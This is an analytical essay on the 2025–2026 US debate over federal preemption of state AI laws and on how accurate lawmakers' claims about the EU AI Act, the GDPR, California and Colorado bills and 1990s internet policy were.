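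In the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman, Darrell Issa, a Californian, called Americans the innovators, the Chinese the duplicators and the Europeans the regulators. He then said California was "rivaling the European Union" in trying to lead on regulation. He wanted a light touch "as in the 1990s when America led the internet revolution".

In *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, Adam Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute argued that if many states separately adopted the European approach to technology policy, the result could be more costly and confusing than the EU's single version. He asked Congress to stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy, by which he meant detailed rules that apply before anyone has been harmed. He contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" philosophy with America's "try-first" one. He told the subcommittee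 that America would never have led in digital technology with "50 State computer bureaus" or a single California Computer Commission licensing interstate computing.

Thierer proposed that Congress preempt state rules on the most advanced models and state requirements for bias audits or impact assessments. Under his plan, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee the safety of advanced models, and Congress could give them more money and authority. In May, Cruz had been suspicious of even a standard-setting role for NIST. Thierer's examples of successful preemption are also in tension with a case against prior approval. He said nobody would want fifty Food and Drug Administrations or fifty Federal Aviation Administrations, but both federal agencies approve products before companies can sell them.

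Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law gave a reason for worrying about California that did not depend on Europe. A farmer can build different pens for pigs sold in California, he said, but training a separate advanced AI model for one state would be a billion-dollar undertaking. A Californian rule on how companies train models would therefore affect users in every state. Frazier would have let states regulate how people use AI, for instance in schools and hospitals, and left model development to the federal government. His distinction shows which state laws create a national problem, which the comparison with Europe had not done.

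Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican who had met companies in Europe the previous month, asked what would happen if the United States followed the EU's model. Thierer said Europe had committed "technological suicide". He said that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology firms were American and two were European.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, disputed the history of the internet that Issa and Thierer relied on. If Congress had banned states from regulating the internet in 2000, he said, the country would have had no data breach notification laws, no general requirement for website privacy policies and no laws stopping employers from demanding workers' social media passwords. He argued that such laws had built the trust that online commerce needed, and that without state privacy and security laws people would still be afraid to give Amazon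 their credit card numbers. That last claim is hard to test, but American technology companies did grow while the laws he listed were in force, so the boom of the 1990s and 2000s does not by itself show that states should stay out.

Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, also criticized the early approach to the internet. He asked how to avoid "the same mistakes we made in the early days of the internet", meaning broad legal protections that in his view had let platforms escape responsibility for copyright infringement and other harms. David Bray of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, replied that the rules had suited the 1990s but that some applications might now need new ones.

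Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, agreed with Thierer that the EU's approach was wrong and said trying to micromanage the workings of AI systems was "doomed to failure". She still opposed preemption while Congress had "nothing put together" to replace state law. Issa completely agreed that preemption without a solution would be badly received. Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, then asked Richards how a company could cope if 17 states each set different tests for the same model. Richards admitted it would be very challenging and said he would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute that preempted state law.

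Rejecting the European model had proved compatible with either supporting or opposing preemption. The members were closer to agreeing that Congress should limit state laws and put federal duties in their place. Frazier even found parts of California's SB 53 worth copying. The bill required developers of advanced models to disclose their safety practices and protected whistleblowers. He called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. Governor Newsom signed it eleven days later.

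### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Trump supported them in a social media post on 18 November, in which he called for one federal standard. He warned that without it China would easily catch up with the United States, and he complained about "Woke AI". He did not mention Europe. The leaders gave up in early December, when House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defence bill was not the best place for the provision.

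DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that a White House draft of an executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November, and that the administration then apparently paused it while Congress tried again. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one told federal officials to put pressure on the states. According to TheWrap's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections*, it gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The order also revived Cruz's idea of using funding to pressure states. It made some broadband funding depend on a state's AI laws and told departments to consider similar conditions for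 other grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons for acting against state laws, and none of them concerns Europe. They are the patchwork of laws, the risk that states would force ideological bias into models, and the effect of one state's rules on other states. Cruz made the comparison with Europe at the signing. According to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*, he told Trump that Clinton had "signed an executive order, just like you're doing" for the internet, then gave the usual figures for the US and European economies.

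Trump described the aim differently. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported him saying that there must be "a central source of approval" for AI developers. The order set up no approval process, and Trump was complaining that companies had to deal with too many authorities. But he was still promising them a single place to get government approval, and Cruz had spent the year warning against government approval of any kind.

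### Bills, drafts and an accord in 2026

The federal proposals of 2026 went further towards regulation than anything Cruz had offered. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a draft that would preempt state law for three years and require audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Obernolte had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Trahan had disputed the comparison with Europe. Under the draft, he would get a shorter pause on state laws in return for the federal requirements she would get during it, much like the trade members had discussed the previous September.

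An audit amounts to prior approval only if a bad result stops the company from releasing its model, but it does let someone other than the developer examine the developer's safety work. In this respect the draft was arguably stricter than the AI Act, which requires providers of the largest models to test them and lets the Commission run its own evaluations, but does not require regular outside audits.

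Senate negotiators went further in a September 2026 draft that contained a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a power to block unsafe models. The blocking power is much closer to prior approval than the duty of care, which courts usually apply after something has gone wrong. But it still lets a company release a model unless the government intervenes, whereas prior approval keeps the model off the market until the government agrees, even if officials are merely slow or undecided. The AI Act gives the Commission a comparable power to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market or have it recalled.

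Cruz kept to his position and blocked a bill that would have given the government access to models before release. This bill, too, fell short of requiring prior approval, because the company would still have decided whether to release its model. But officials who had seen a model in advance would have been better placed to object to it. At Cruz's May 2025 hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft had welcomed federal leadership on "pre-release reviews".

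The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for their internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. The companies do not need the auditors' permission to release a model, and because the commitments are voluntary, they are weaker than any of the duties in the congressional drafts. Even so, a Republican White House was asking the largest American developers to undergo audits, which Cruz had counted in May 2025 among the European ideas that Biden's executive order had brought to America.

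## How accurate the claims about Europe and the 1990s were

### Prior approval and its cost

Cruz most often claimed that Europe makes companies ask for permission before they release AI. This is false for general-purpose models. The developer of a very large model must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for an answer.

The charge that companies need permission to sell high-risk systems is false for most uses and roughly true for two groups. Companies check their own hiring, credit and education tools. The first group is biometrics. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that this is the only Annex III area in which a company may need an outside certifier. The second group is products, such as many medical devices, that already needed a certificate under older EU safety law. If a certifier refuses, the company cannot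 sell the product. Many American makers of medical devices also need permission at home, from the Food and Drug Administration.

The biometrics exception may be wider than it looks, because a provider can skip the outside check only if it has applied the official technical standards, and those standards are late. The Omnibus also made the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for the Act, responsible for these checks when a system's maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must delegate the testing to certifiers, who act on the Commission's behalf. This arrangement is the closest the Act comes to the government approval process Cruz described, but it dates from more than a year after his hearing and affects few products.

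Two complaints from the House hearing also need correcting. Marc Bhargava recalled that Article 10 required data to be "free of errors". The Commission's 2021 draft did require that, but the final law adds "to the best extent possible". Guthrie gave €330,000 as the cost of a single requirement. That figure is the top of a range that starts at €193,000, from a 2021 study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS for the Commission. The estimates are for a company that sets up a quality management system from scratch. Many established manufacturers already have one, so the complaint is fairest for start-ups. The Omnibus now lets most small and medium-sized companies meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest.

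### The delayed launches

Altman's complaint that new OpenAI products reached the EU late was accurate, but the AI Act is very unlikely to have been the reason. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, almost three months after he spoke. The provisions in force when he spoke, on banned practices and staff training, set no procedure for releasing a model. A company may delay a product because it expects new rules, but Altman was describing a process that already existed.

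Data protection law fits the facts better than the AI Act does. In Lima-Strong's transcript, Altman mentions the EU "and a handful of other countries". When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in April 2025, it left out the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The AI Act does not apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland, but both have data protection laws close to the GDPR. Regulators had also used the GDPR against AI products. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the EU that June after the Irish authority raised questions. A year later Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant after the Irish authority asked it to delay training on users' posts.

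The Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can favour their own services, explains other delays. Apple cited it in June 2024 when it withheld several AI features from European iPhones. The law applies only to companies the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and OpenAI was not one of them in May 2025. Lummis, who blamed the GDPR, was therefore more accurate than anyone who blamed the AI Act, although these products usually did reach Europe eventually.

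### California and Colorado

The claim that California's SB 1047 was "overwhelmingly defeated" was wrong. The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The claim that the bill copied the EU is also weak. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, a computing threshold ten times the AI Act's and equal to the one in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The safety plan resembles the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk, and the annual audit is stricter than anything in those rules. But developers would not have needed a licence, so Cruz's comparison with a department of motor vehicles fails. The bill also had no equivalent of the Act's largest part, the rules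 for high-risk uses. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, a position closer to the European approach than the bill's own.

Colorado's law more plausibly draws on Europe's. As passed in 2024, it borrows the AI Act's categories, regulating "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about jobs, loans, education, housing, insurance or health care, and dividing the duties between those who develop a system and those who use it. Amba Kak described it as basic disclosures and impact assessments, but it also requires a risk-management programme. It is still a much lighter law than the AI Act, with no list of banned practices, no conformity assessment, no public register of systems and no rules for general-purpose models. Its central duty, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, is an idea from American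 law. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, compared with millions of euros under the AI Act.

### The funding gap and the size of the two economies

Cruz's figure for AI start-up funding comes from Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which the former president of the European Central Bank wrote at the Commission's request. Cruz quoted it correctly. American companies receive 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. (ANSA (2024) and heise online's *Draghi competition report* both describe these as shares of funding for the leading AI start-ups.)

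He was wrong that the report "directly blames" regulation for the gap. Draghi gives the figure in a paragraph about Europe's fragmented single market. Draghi argues that European start-ups cannot easily expand across 27 countries, so they have weaker growth prospects and seek less capital, and many of the most promising turn to American investors and customers instead. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Draghi also names weak links between universities and business, public research money split among national governments, and a shortage of venture capital. EU funds raise 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent for American funds. Fortune (2026) likewise reports that a lack of funding drives start-ups out of Europe.

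Draghi next criticises regulation harshly. He counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He says many of the laws dictate business practices in advance to avert possible risks, citing the AI Act's extra duties for the largest models as an example. In his view, the cost of complying favours large companies, which are often not European. Cruz could have quoted any of these criticisms. But some of the burden comes from differences between national rules or from requirements that governments add to EU law, and repealing the AI Act would not remove those.

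Cruz's comparison of the two economies holds at market exchange rates. By World Bank figures, the US economy and the combined economy of today's 27 EU members were each a little under $7 trillion in 1993, and by 2024 the US economy was about 50 percent larger. Guthrie's claim that the two were equal in 2008 and are now 75 percent apart fits the eurozone better than the EU. Together, the two chairmen's figures weaken their argument, because if the economies were equal in both 1993 and 2008, the United States gained no lasting lead in those fifteen years, which included the whole dot-com boom.

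Exchange rates distort these comparisons, because a weak euro makes Europe look smaller in dollars. At constant 2015 prices, Draghi finds that the gap grew from slightly more than 15 percent in 2002 to 30 percent in 2023. At purchasing-power parity, which corrects for differences in what money buys, the gap in 2023 was only 12 percent. The gap per person on that measure rose from 31 to 34 percent, so most of it already existed at the start of the period. Draghi warns that all such figures are only indicative. The US population has also grown by about 30 percent since 1993, compared with 6 percent in the EU, which accounts for roughly half of the difference Cruz quoted.

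Cruz's claim about the role of technology is better supported. Draghi writes that without the tech sector, European productivity would have grown about as fast as American productivity over the past twenty years. He traces the divergence to the mid-1990s, when Europe failed to make the most of the internet. The shale boom is a plausible factor too, since European companies pay four to five times as much for natural gas as American companies do. The AI Act dates from 2024, so it can't have caused any of this, and most of it predates the GDPR as well.

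Sean Heather's count of leading AI models was also sound. The radio station 97.9 WEVE reports that Draghi used the same numbers in a September 2025 speech. Thierer's claim that European businesses spend 40 percent of their IT budgets on compliance is weaker evidence. The figure appears to come from a survey for Amazon Web Services in which companies estimated their own costs, and it covers all kinds of regulation.

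### What the GDPR studies show

The best evidence that European digital regulation has harmed innovation concerns the GDPR. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law took effect. Relative to the American trend, the number of deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The comparison with the United States helps rule out worldwide causes, but the study covers only the first few months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

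*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. The study had no unaffected app store for comparison, so other changes at Google may explain part of the drop. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud provider and found that European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms two years after the law took effect. It estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20 percent. Some of these losses may be intended, since one aim of a privacy law is to make companies collect less data. The studies measure the costs to business but not the value of the privacy that people gained.

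Anu Bradford makes the opposing case in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the article in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record. She argues that four differences other than regulation explain most of the technology gap: Europe has no true digital single market, its companies can draw on less capital, bankruptcy is harsher on founders who fail, and it attracts fewer talented immigrants. Her evidence is broad and historical, so it cannot show how much each factor contributes or that regulation contributes little.

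The studies and Bradford's argument are compatible, because a law can do measurable harm without being the main reason for a gap that is decades old. If the first study's effects had been permanent and applied to AI start-ups, fewer and smaller deals would together have cut funding by about half. Undoing that would raise Europe's share from 6 to around 12 percent, still far below America's 61. This evidence supports both Bilirakis's claim that the GDPR had chilled innovation and Trahan's claim that regulation does not explain why Europe has so few technology giants. No comparable study supported Bilirakis's further claim that the AI Act already had many of the same effects in May 2025, when most of the Act did not yet apply.

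### The 1990s

Cruz's account of American policy contains two errors. The 1998 moratorium on internet taxes was for three years, not ten as he said. He also told Trump that Clinton had signed an "executive order", but the document was a memorandum to federal agencies. The difference in content matters more than the form, because Clinton told the Treasury to work with the states against discriminatory taxes, whereas Trump's order created a task force to sue states. Cruz was also only partly right to call the Telecommunications Act of 1996 deregulation, because it required the regional Bell companies to get approval before moving into long-distance service.

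His description of Europe in the same period is even less accurate. He said in September 2025 that Europe had chosen prior approval for the internet, but Article 4 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, the EU's main internet law of the time, provides that online services "may not be made subject to prior authorisation". The directive also protected hosting companies from liability for users' illegal material if they did not know of it and removed it promptly once they did. This protection is narrower than Section 230's but close to that of the American copyright law of 1998. The directive also forbade governments to make hosting companies monitor everything their users posted.

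The Data Protection Directive of 1995 supports Cruz better. It generally required companies to notify a national authority before they processed personal data by computer, and it required governments to examine especially risky uses in advance. The United States had no general privacy law. *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) found that the EU's extension of its privacy rules to electronic communications in 2002 made banner advertisements in Europe about 65 percent less effective at persuading people to buy. So Europe regulated personal data more heavily than the United States, but it did not put the internet as a whole under a system of permits.

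The common GSM standard for mobile phones helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders in the 1990s, a well-known counterexample to Cruz's remark that European standards "killed tech in Europe." The AI Act's troubles are also evidence against his remark, since the EU blames them partly on standards that arrived late.

The 1998 internet tax moratorium is a poor precedent for a ban on state AI laws, though it shows that Congress can protect a new industry from one kind of state burden. The moratorium covered only taxes and let states keep those they already levied on internet access, while the 2025 proposal would have suspended existing AI laws too. A tax on internet access is also much easier to identify than a law "regulating" AI. States could still regulate the internet after 1998, so the growth that followed does not show what happens when they are unable to regulate.

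### What Europe has changed since

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The code is voluntary and most leading American developers found it acceptable, which counts against Cruz's claim of "command and control", though Meta's refusal gives his side some support.

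The Digital Omnibus supports the critics more strongly. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start, and postponed them to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market before the duties apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities using them get only a limited reprieve. The Omnibus also weakens the duty to train staff in AI and moves machinery from the Act's direct rules to its own safety law. In the Omnibus, the European Union concedes that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and blames late standards and member states that were slow to set up the bodies needed to apply the law. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the wider effort to simplify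 EU rules responds partly to Draghi's report, which Cruz had quoted.

The postponement also weakens one of the critics' arguments. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, the main target of Heather's testimony, have not yet applied to any company, so nobody can measure their effect on innovation. The Act is still organised by risk, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. The Omnibus also added a ban, starting in December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Guthrie had praised the Take It Down Act for targeting a similar harm, but the European ban also covers the tools that produce the images.

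Enforcement has become stronger since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and restrict or recall it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's expanded role among the main changes in the Omnibus. The Commission's new powers give some weight to Bilirakis's worry about unfair targeting of American companies, which make most of the largest models. But the targeting would be unfair only if the Commission treated them worse than European companies for the same conduct.
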